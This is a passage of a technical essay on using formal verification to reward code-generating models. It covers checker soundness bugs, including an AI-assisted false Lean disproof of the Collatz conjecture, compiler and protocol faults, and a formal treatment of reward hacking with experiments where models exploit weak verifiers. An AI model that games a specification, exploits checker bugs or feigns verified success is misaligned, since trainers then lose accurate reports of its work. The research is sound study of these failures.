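The proof specialist contributed less. Without it, the best code-generation result was 88.7%, or 110 tasks. Smaller models also improved less. One with 14 billion parameters rose from 41.8% to 50.0%.

### A verified program and a working patch

All these figures count programs that meet their specifications. A further experiment used tests that were not derived from the proofs. It used SWE-Proof, a benchmark that pairs real issues in Python projects with formal specifications of the behaviour a fix requires. For each issue, the model had to submit a patch for the project and a small program in Nagini's version of Python, with a proof that the program met the specification. The patch was checked against the project's own tests, which the model never saw.

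At its best, the model fully verified the Nagini program in 88.1% of the 109 held-out issues, up from 76.1% before training. Its patches passed the tests for at most 72.5%, up from 59.6%. The data do not support treating the difference of about 16 points as the rate at which a program meets its specification but fails to do what people wanted.

The two figures come from different training steps. The verification rate peaked at step 20, when 67.9% of patches passed. The patch pass rate peaked at step 35, when the verification rate was 87.2%. The gap between the two rates was 20.2 points at step 20 and 14.7 points at step 35, and each rate has a standard error of roughly four points.

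More fundamentally, the proof and the tests concern different code. The proof covers the Nagini program, which models the required behaviour in isolation. Nothing proves that the patch behaves the same way inside a project with thousands of other lines. At step 35, at least 16 issues had a verified program and a failed patch. In any of them, the specification might have omitted something the tests check, the patch might have implemented a correct specification poorly, or the tests might have been wrong.

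The rise in successful patches was not due to proof-based reward alone, because hidden tests also scored the patches during training, and a complete fix earned a bonus of 3, versus 2 for a complete proof. A model can also become good at proving things about its small program without becoming much better at repairing the project. In a second run, without the proof specialist, verification reached 89.9%, slightly higher than in the main run, but the share of successful patches showed no reliable upward trend.

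### The audit protects the specification it is given

Experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before any software compared it with Alpöge's theorem. The integrity audit performs only the comparison. Ma and colleagues describe the specification in the code-generation tasks as the only statement of what the program is for. The reward can therefore be based only on whether a program meets that specification.

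The first specification of the largest-element function is too weak. Under it, the program that always returns 2,147,483,647 passes the audit and scores 3, while a correct search with an incomplete loop invariant scores at most 1.

The audit would penalize a model even for repairing the specification. If the model added the missing line that requires the result to occur in the array, it would score 0 for altering the specification, even if its program were correct and its proof complete.

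## What can go wrong in a proved program even when its specification is right?

The repaired largest-element specification matches what the programmer wanted, but a search proved to meet it can still crash or return the wrong number, because the proof is about a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings. The proof shows that program p meets specification S if the assumptions A hold. If any of these assumptions is false, the program may still work, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it to.

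Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, use the term trusted computing base for everything that has to be right for the guarantee to hold. Apart from the specification, it includes:

- the checker, along with the scripts that run it and report its verdict
- axioms about code that nobody has verified, such as a claim that a library function reads a whole file into the array
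- the compiler, the operating system and the processor
- the environment, for example how much memory the program gets and whether the network can deliver a message twice

Axioms need particular care, because a false one can make every statement provable, and an integrity audit ignores those that came with the task.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from the postmortem in which Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained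 why.

A bug in Lean's kernel made it possible to prove the statement False, and from it the negation of the Collatz conjecture, by using an ill-formed value in a type definition. Data types in Lean can have parameters, as a list type has a parameter for the type of its elements. When one such type occurs inside the definition of another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle it. The kernel dropped any parameter that did not appear in the type's contents, so it never checked the value supplied for that parameter. Lean's usual front end would have caught the ill-formed value, but a program written in Lean can bypass the front end and send a definition straight to the kernel.

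Nanoda did check the parameter, but the older version did not check a type name in one kind of expression, and the disproof used that kind of expression exactly where the official kernel checked nothing. The current version of nanoda already had a fix. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready for review one hour later and released it after Joachim Breitner suggested improvements. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

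Lean's record in the summer of 2026 only partly supports the Hindustan Times article on the Riemann hypothesis, which argues that cross-checking works because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Another checker, lean4lean, lacked the same check as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe two further faults in the kernel's logic that allowed a proof of False. One was in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons, and the checker nanoda caught the proofs that exploited it. The other was in how the kernel decides whether an expression is a proposition, and nanoda accepted the bogus proof.

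Some false proofs relied on faults outside the kernel's logic. On machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a meaningless proof that Lean marked as checked because of a bug in a function that extracts substrings.

Language models helped find several of these faults. Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 for code review at the time. OpenAI's internal models found the fault in the stored comparisons, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for it. The people involved reported what they found. A model that came across such a fault in training would be rewarded for a false proof, which would make it more likely to use the fault again.

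### Compilers and processors

A proof about source code carries over to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it along with ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, and a test script compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually shows which. This method, called differential testing, needs no separate statement of the right answer. Using it, they reported more than 325 bugs in three years.

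Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert silently generate wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. One mishandled a comparison with a negative number, making a function return 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model set no limit on the offset in one instruction, though the processor allows only 16 bits for it, a range of −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert generated an offset of −44,432, but the assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

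Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith and found no wrong-code bugs in its verified middle stages. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages. This contrast is good evidence that the proof prevented a common class of error, although random testing cannot show that no bugs exist.

Models of processors can also have omissions that no assembler will catch. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets through work a processor does before determining whether that work is needed. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, observed on a security mailing list that formal proofs had been no defence, because processors turned out to behave differently from people's models of them.

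### The code around the verified code

Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, in which several servers hold copies of the same data and have to stay consistent despite crashes and lost messages. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were all research prototypes, the first verified in Dafny and the other two in the proof assistant Coq. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, running tests that duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

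| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumes that one network read returns a whole request, and crashes on a partial one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooks a crash of the solver and passes every program |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion in a client program repeats the condition just tested, so it is always true |
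| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, ran Dafny on each file and read its output. If the solver crashed, Dafny printed its usual closing message and then a second message about the crash, but NuBuild stopped reading after the first, so it passed even programs that asserted false. The solver crashed because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries. Anyone who trained a model using a script with this fault would give full reward to whatever the model submitted.

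One of the 11 shim-layer bugs was a crash in code that Coq had generated from a verified function in Verdi. The function listed the entries that a lagging server had missed, calling itself once for each. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory. Its result would have been correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory the calculation needed.

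Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, which are hard to implement. They found none, whereas users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

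One explanation for the absence of protocol bugs is redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the program has a bug and the specification or verifier also has a fault that hides that particular bug. Programmers who are trying to write correct code rarely introduce a bug that happens to match such a fault. The argument is weaker for a program produced by a search for anything the checker will accept, because the search can find a bug that the checker misses. The Collatz disproof exploited separate faults in two checkers.

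### KRACK

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a new key. The device installs the key after the third message, then encrypts each packet with it and a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef 2017) notes that researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure.

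The attack exploits the rule for lost messages:

1. The attacker, relaying messages between device and access point, holds back the fourth message.
2. The access point receives no confirmation and sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets its nonce to the starting value.
4. The next packets reuse nonces that the device has already used.

The encryption XORs (⊕) each message m with a stream of bits k that depends on the key and the nonce. Two packets with the same nonce therefore have ciphertexts c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂. An attacker who can guess the first message can calculate the second. The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about the handshake remains true. Its proof did not model the installation of keys, and the proof for the encryption assumed that nonces would not repeat.

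The standard allowed the reinstallation, so devices that followed it were vulnerable. Repairing the standard took more than one attempt. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed the official countermeasure by combining handshake messages with messages from a power-saving mode. The device first installed a new group key, used by other devices on the network too, and the attacker then made it reinstall an older one.

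Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to include the KRACK attacks in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). The model included the power-saving mode and let the attacker exploit repeated nonces. Without countermeasures, it was vulnerable to KRACK. With certain later countermeasures added, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. Their proof covers only the mechanisms in the model, which they chose partly because of attacks that others had already found.

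KRACK could count as a false assumption or as a specification that was too weak. The encryption assumed fresh nonces, which the handshake did not guarantee. The specification could also be called too weak because people use WPA2 to keep their traffic private, and a secret key is only a means to that. A specification that required private traffic would have ruled out the attack, provided that the model also included key reinstallation.

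### Repairs that need no knowledge of intent

Developers can find and repair a fault in a checker without asking what a program is for. No valid proof of False exists, so a checker that accepts a proof of False has a bug, as does a build tool that passes a program asserting false. Differential testing can also expose compiler faults this way. Testers can also compare unverified code with the assumptions that the verified code makes about it. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that runs such tests and checks specifications and verifiers, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Testing will miss some faults, but developers can repair each one it finds against a written standard: the rules of the logic, the definition of C or a stated assumption.

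Comparing compilers' results can reveal a bug only where the language standard defines what the result should be. If a C program overflows a signed integer, for example, two compilers can produce different results and both be correct. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and 52 unspecified, and Yang and colleagues had to design Csmith so that these would not affect its results.

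When an assumption turns out to be false, someone has to decide whether to change the code or the assumption. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one. Fonseca and colleagues classed this as a shim-layer bug, but they could also have called it a specification error, because they define a specification as including its assumptions about the environment. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds whenever communication behaves as their model assumes, and suggested several remedies, including not using UDP and extending the model. The right remedy depends on the networks the system is meant for. A precondition is also an assumption, in this case about the caller, and judging whether it should allow an empty array, for example, takes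 some knowledge of intent.

People also disagree about how much of a product the word "verified" covers. In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), Symbolic Software recounts publishing five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs answered that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

The specification bug that Fonseca and colleagues reported in IronFleet was hard to classify. IronFleet's server discarded duplicate requests so that each request was carried out exactly once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They counted the omission as a bug because applications generally expect requests to take effect only once. IronFleet's developers had known of the omission but disagreed that it was a bug, because they did not consider the requirement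 part of the consistency property they had set out to prove, and an application could discard duplicates itself. In response, they added a comment to the source code explaining that the specification does not cover exactly-once behaviour.

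## Could a perfect verifier still be hacked?

No improvement to Dafny would have settled the dispute over IronFleet's duplicate requests, because the program met its specification with the feature switched off. A code reward can fail in the same way. To separate this failure from the limits of verifiers, imagine an oracle that instantly and correctly decides whether any program meets the specification. Rice's theorem rules out such software, but suppose a trainer has the oracle anyway, the compiler and processor work correctly, and the other assumptions behind a proof hold. A model could still earn more reward while doing less of what the programmer wanted.

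### Reward and true value

For a single request, let S now stand for the set of programs that meet the specification, and I for the set that do what the programmer wanted. Treating intent as a fixed set is a simplification, because people often work out what they want as they go. A policy assigns a probability to each program the model could write. The oracle gives a reward of 1 to a program in S and 0 to any other, so a policy's average reward is the probability of writing a program in S. Its true value is the probability of writing a program in I.

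Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a proxy reward, which training maximizes, with the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

```
J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)   and   J_true(π) > J_true(π′)
```

where J is a policy's average reward. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress and makes things worse.

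One example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is not hackable, because a higher score never means fewer clean rooms.

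That safety disappears once the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans all three rooms on nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth averages 1.8 points and 2.7 rooms a day. If it switches to cleaning only the attic and the bedroom every day, its score rises to 2 points a day while the number of rooms it cleans falls to 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Two non-trivial rewards are hackable over the set of all policies in a finite environment unless they are equivalent. The proof is short if a policy may pick another policy at random and stick to it. If two rewards never ranked a pair of policies in opposite orders, one policy would be best under both and another worst under both. Any other policy would earn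 the same proxy reward as some mixture of the best and worst policies, and the same true reward as some possibly different mixture. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would earn more than the policy on one reward and less on the other. So the two mixtures must match for each policy, which makes the rewards equivalent.

### The oracle's reward is hackable

A direct proof for the oracle is even shorter. Suppose S and I differ and each contains some but not all programs, so that neither reward is trivial.

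If the specification is too weak, S contains an unwanted program w. One policy writes a wanted program g half the time and, the other half, a program r that violates the specification. Its true value is at least 1/2 and its reward is at most 1/2. A policy that always writes w has a true value of 0 and a reward of 1, so switching to it raises the reward and lowers the true value.

If the specification is too strong, S leaves out a wanted program c. A policy that always writes c has a true value of 1 and a reward of 0. Another policy writes a program s that meets the specification half the time and an unwanted program b the other half. Its reward is at least 1/2 and its true value is at most 1/2, so moving from the first policy to the second is also a hack.

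When S and I differ, at least one of these cases applies. The oracle's verdicts in the proof are all correct, so a more accurate verifier would not help. Hacking is impossible only if S equals I exactly or one of the rewards is trivial. A specification that every program meets cannot be hacked in this sense, because no change of policy raises its reward, but for the same reason it cannot be used to train a model. Exact equality is hard to achieve with a long specification, and Ma and colleagues report a median length of 117 lines in SWE-Proof.

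The table shows a possible change of policy for each kind of fault.

| Specification and policy | Wanted and verified | Verified only | Wanted but rejected | Neither | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak, before | 30% | 5% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 30% |
| Too weak, after | 10% | 60% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Too strong, before | 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Too strong, after | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

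Suppose a specification for finding the largest element is too weak because it requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. At first, the model writes programs that try to find the largest element, though many have bugs. By the end of training, most of its programs just return 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit signed integer, which satisfies the specification. The model's reward doubles, while the true value of its programs falls by two thirds.

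In the example of a too strong specification, the programmer would accept the position of any largest element, but the specification demands the earliest. At first, the model writes many programs that return the latest position. It later stops writing these and writes more that return the earliest, but it also makes more mistakes.

Both changes count as hacks, but their effects differ if users receive only the programs that the oracle accepts. When the specification is too weak, the share of accepted programs that do what was wanted falls from 86% to 14%. When it is too strong, every accepted program still does what was wanted, and users receive twice as many as before. The value lost in this second case was all in programs that the oracle would have rejected.

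### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts any reversal, however small, between any two policies, however unlikely training is to reach them. They also write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. For example, 90% of the time a model might write a program that passes verification and does what the programmer wants, and fail otherwise. If it changes to writing such programs 85% of the time and programs that pass verification but aren't what the programmer wants 10% of the time, its proxy reward rises from 90% to 95% while its true value falls from 90% to 85%.

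Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that in any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, every reward has a non-trivial partner that is neither equivalent to it nor hackable with it. With the oracle, for example, no hack exists if the specification is too weak but not too strong, there is only one request, and the model always writes the same program for it. A wanted program already earns the full reward, so switching to another program cannot earn more. Hacking becomes possible with two requests. A model that solves one and fails the other scores a half on both reward and true value, and it can raise its reward to 1 while lowering its true value to 0 by writing an unwanted but verified program for each.

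A training run passes through finitely many policies, one per update, so the theorem cannot show that any particular run will go wrong. Whether a run does depends on which policies its updates produce.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the conditions for a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. An oracle with a specification that is too weak but not too strong is such a verifier. They model training as a smooth climb in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

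```
(1 − q) dp/dt − p dq/dt
```

Correctness therefore falls whenever p dq/dt is greater than (1 − q) dp/dt. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and a quarter of those are hacks. If an update raises acceptance by 1 percentage point and the hacked share by 2, the extra acceptance adds 0.75 points of correctness but the shift towards hacks removes 1.2, so correctness falls by almost half a point even though reward rises.

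Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the model's parameters tie different answers together. For each group of answers, let s be the direction in which a change of parameters most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. With G for correct answers, H for hacks and N for rejected answers, the hacked share grows exactly when

```
(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0
```

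Moya and colleagues call the squared term hack bias. It is never negative, and it gives hacks more influence over each update as their share of the rewarded answers grows. The other term, which they call correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. Suppose a model's rejected programs contain long, muddled loops, its correct programs contain short loops and its hacks contain none. An update towards simpler programs would then help the hacks most. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, it outweighs hack bias.

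In the simplest case, with one request, one answer in each group and a separate parameter for each answer, the condition reduces to whether the hack is already more common than the correct answer. Training a model that starts at 30% correct and 5% hacks, as in the table, would therefore reduce its share of hacks and would not produce the policy in the next row. If the model instead started at 5% correct and 30% hacks, training would move it towards the hack.

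When answers share parameters, a majority of correct answers is no longer enough to ensure that correctness rises. Moya and colleagues ran simulations in which the verifier initially accepted two thirds of answers. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted answers, correctness rose throughout. At 30%, it rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. At 50%, it fell throughout. Changing only the features of the rejected answers could make the decline start earlier or prevent it.

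They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given table. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and at least one error in the other ten, so copying the hint earned the reward. After twenty rounds of Group Relative Policy Optimization, the share of answers the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

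This verifier never misapplied its specification, "the last two digits are right", so the experiment is an example of an oracle whose specification is too weak. It also shows a limit of the simple model by Rad and colleagues, which predicts improvement whenever J is positive. At the start, the verifier accepted all the correct answers and about 56% of the wrong ones, so J was 0.44. J then fell because the model being trained learned to write wrong answers that passed, and by the end the verifier accepted 99% of the wrong answers.

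Moya and colleagues designed the task to be hackable, and their supervised training had already taught the model to copy the hint, so the numbers don't measure how often such collapses happen. Tan observed specification hacking in training with proofs, where nobody had planted a hint.

### What the training record cannot reveal

In this experiment, a trainer who watched only the reward would have seen steady success. Moya and colleagues prove that even a record of every prompt, answer, reward, parameter and gradient would not have helped.

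Suppose two programmers supply the unrepaired largest-element specification with no other description. One wants the largest element. The other wants any number that no element exceeds, perhaps to decide how much space to reserve, and would accept 2,147,483,647. The oracle gives both programmers the same verdicts, so if their training runs start from the same model and use the same random choices, the runs are identical at every step. A monitor that relies on the record alone must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so it is wrong about one of them. No automatic correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without reducing correct answers, because the two programmers disagree about which answers are hacks.

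The result does not apply to a monitor that knows more about the task. A person who knew that the first programmer wanted the largest element could read a few programs and spot one that never accesses the array. Moya and colleagues added such knowledge by labeling some accepted answers as correct or incorrect, and adjusted each update to make the known hacks less likely. With labels for about a quarter of the accepted answers, or 72 labels per run on average, the digit model reached 95.2% correctness instead of 2.2%. Software could supply these labels because the full task was simple to check. If a program's specification is wrong, the labels have to come from another source.

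### Training with an exact score alongside

Measuring how much harm an imperfect reward does requires a task where software can compute the true reward exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses access policies, which are rules that allow or block an action based on features such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policies have ten features with 124,416 possible combinations of values, so software can check them all and find every minimal set of features that settles a given decision. The model has to explain decisions by citing the features responsible, and the exact score rewards it for citing those features and leaving out the others.

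Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the verifier in seven ways and trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each version. The exact verifier also scored every answer, without influencing training. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on policies held out from training. The table shows its final true score for six of the verifiers, with two values where they repeated the run.

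| What the training verifier rewarded | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Citations cover a smallest sufficient set, extra ones ignored | 0.692 |
| Correct decision, whatever the explanation | 0.714 |
| Exact score, but misreading each feature's citation 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score for a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |

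The verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough is the closest to the largest-element example. Its calculation was exact, but it omitted the requirement not to cite irrelevant features. As a result, the model cited more irrelevant features, going from about 6 per answer to 7.5 in one run and from about 5 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier gave the final model a score of 0.940 on held-out policies, but the true score was 0.667.

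Rewarding only the decision failed for another reason. Nearly all the model's decisions were already correct, so all its attempts usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier with a missing rule did no measurable harm. It was wrong about some decisions but still ranked better explanations above worse ones in most cases, and the training method mainly uses the ranking. So a reward can be hackable by the strict definition and still train a model well.

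The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, training with the verifier that ignored irrelevant citations produced a lower true score than exact training in all ten runs, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. But the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the smaller effect. The task was also to explain decisions rather than to write programs.

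In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers when training models to add decimal numbers. With an exact verifier, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. The researchers then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it but mostly still did the arithmetic, and their accuracy levelled off below the level reached with the exact verifier. When it was "python", the models wrote code followed by an invented output, and their accuracy collapsed to almost zero. The initial error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but it did more harm.

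Wrongly rejected answers mostly just slowed training. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. A specification that is too strong may therefore do little lasting harm if the model can find another way to write a correct program.

The most direct evidence about code is more reassuring. "Passes these tests" is also a specification, though usually a very weak one, and running the tests with a time limit shows whether a program meets it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks with about three tests each, and a second copy with about a hundred different tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on held-out tasks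 the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

Zhang judged that nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and the rate of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps. These programs looked like honest attempts that happened to pass. No single trick worked across tasks the way copying the hint did for Moya and colleagues, so training had less to reinforce. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training runs. Stronger models may find more to exploit. *The Verification Horizon* describes verifiers that guide a model well at first but fail once it becomes too capable for them.

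### What removing undecidability would buy

An oracle would still be useful because it would immediately reward programs that meet their specification but that the model cannot prove correct, including those with no proof in a given formal system.

Better models cannot provide all of this by themselves. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) consider a model that proposes proofs and a checker that tests each one, with a limit on the number of attempts. Any proof the pair reports is correct, but however good the model is, the pair fails to prove infinitely many provable statements. Kang and Kim conclude that a better model finds more of the proofs that exist, but its failure to find one never shows that none exists.

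A sound verifier can itself err only by withholding reward from programs that meet the specification, and in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, that kind of error mostly slowed training. Plateaus and collapses came from rewarding wrong answers, which a sound verifier does only when the specification is too weak. A perfect verifier would still reward those answers, and would also reward some unwanted programs that an ordinary verifier rejects only because it cannot find a proof.

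For the model whose only wrong program is the constant 2,147,483,647, an oracle would raise J from −0.7 to 0 under the unrepaired specification, because it would accept every correct search instead of 30% of them. But the correct searches and the constant would then earn the same reward, so training would not favor either. Adding the line that requires the result to occur in the array would raise J to 1 with the oracle, and to 0.3 even with the old verifier.

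## How can a specification miss what the programmer wanted?

One extra line fixed the specification for finding the largest element. An author has to strengthen the obvious specification for sorting several times before it excludes the programs nobody wants, even though sorting looks hardly any more difficult.

### Sorting, one line at a time

Suppose a programmer wants a list of whole numbers in ascending order. The obvious postcondition is that the output is sorted:

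```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
```

Here a is the input, r is the output and |r| is the output's length. A program that always returns the empty list meets this postcondition, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The author might therefore require the output to be as long as the input:

```
  ensures |r| == |a|
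```

A program can now return a list of zeros of the right length. To tie the output to the input's values, the author adds:

```
  ensures forall x :: x in r <==> x in a
```

Input and output now have the same set of elements, but a set does not record how often each element occurs. A program could drop the repeats, sort what is left and then repeat the largest element until the length is right, so that 1, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 2. This program is correct on every list without repeats, so a reader or a small test could easily miss the fault. A multiset, which does count repeats, closes the gap:

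```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

The output must now be a permutation of the input, which makes the lines about length and set redundant. *An Exercise in Invariant-based Programming with Interactive and Automatic Theorem Prover Support* (2012) uses the same two conditions for sorting, that the output is in order and that it preserves all the original values. For whole numbers, these conditions allow only one output for each input.

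A specification for sorting records by one field can leave open the order of records that match in that field. Suppose a mail program lists messages in order of arrival and the user sorts them by sender. The program may then shuffle messages from the same sender among themselves. A user who expected those messages to stay in order of arrival wanted a stable sort. The programmer can also require this in the specification, for example by adding that each sender's messages must be in the same order before and after sorting.

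None of the requirements so far limits time or memory. A program could generate the permutations of a list of numbers one by one and return the first that is sorted. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion permutations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. The program always halts, so requiring a proof of termination does not exclude it. The author could rule it out by making the program count its steps and limiting the count in the postcondition, but has to think of doing so.

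### One wrong clause in a search

All the faulty sorting specifications are too weak. Agarwal and colleagues use a search task to show that preconditions and postconditions can each be wrong in either direction. The program receives a sorted array and a number k, and must return the first position of k, or −1 if k is absent. A correct specification in Dafny is:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (p: int)
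  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures p == -1 ==> k !in a[..]
  ensures p != -1 ==> 0 <= p < a.Length && a[p] == k && k !in a[..p]
```

The last condition, `k !in a[..p]`, means that k does not occur before position p. The table shows four ways to spoil this specification.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The precondition has `<` instead of `<=` | It excludes arrays with repeats. A binary search that stops at any match can be proved, but for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] it returns 2 instead of 1 |
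| There is no precondition | A correct binary search cannot be proved, because it fails on unsorted arrays such as [3, 2, 3]. A program that checks every element in turn can |
| The postcondition lacks `k !in a[..p]` | Any position of k is acceptable, so the search that stops at any match can again be proved |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | No answer is acceptable when k is absent, so no program that halts can be proved |

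With the stricter precondition, a model would earn full reward for the wrong search without using any trick, because stopping at any match is correct on every array the precondition allows.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, show a draft specification with faults in both conditions. The task is to decide whether an array is a sorted array that someone has rotated, by moving some elements from the front to the back. The precondition requires more than one element, so a program may crash on an empty array. The postcondition is a one-way implication:

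```
  ensures result ==> SortedAndRotated(a)
```

If a specification says only that a result of true implies some property, a program that always returns false meets it, because an implication holds whenever its first part is false. The programmer needs `<==>`, "if and only if", instead.

A missing requirement is easy to overlook. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a model-written specification, labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for finding the common elements of two arrays. It requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but not every common element to be in the result, so a program can satisfy it by returning the empty list. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) shows that the specification also accepts a result with only one of the common values.

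A postcondition can be too strong even if a program can satisfy it. Feng and colleagues' system added a tie-breaking rule to some specifications that the request did not contain, because the system favored tasks with a single right answer. A model can still earn the reward by following the rule, but an equally good program that breaks ties differently gets no reward.

### Contradictions

A precondition that no input satisfies excludes everything, though each of its clauses may look reasonable. Suppose an author changes a search from ascending to descending arrays and forgets to delete the old line:

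```
  requires a.Length > 1
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] < a[j]
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] > a[j]
```

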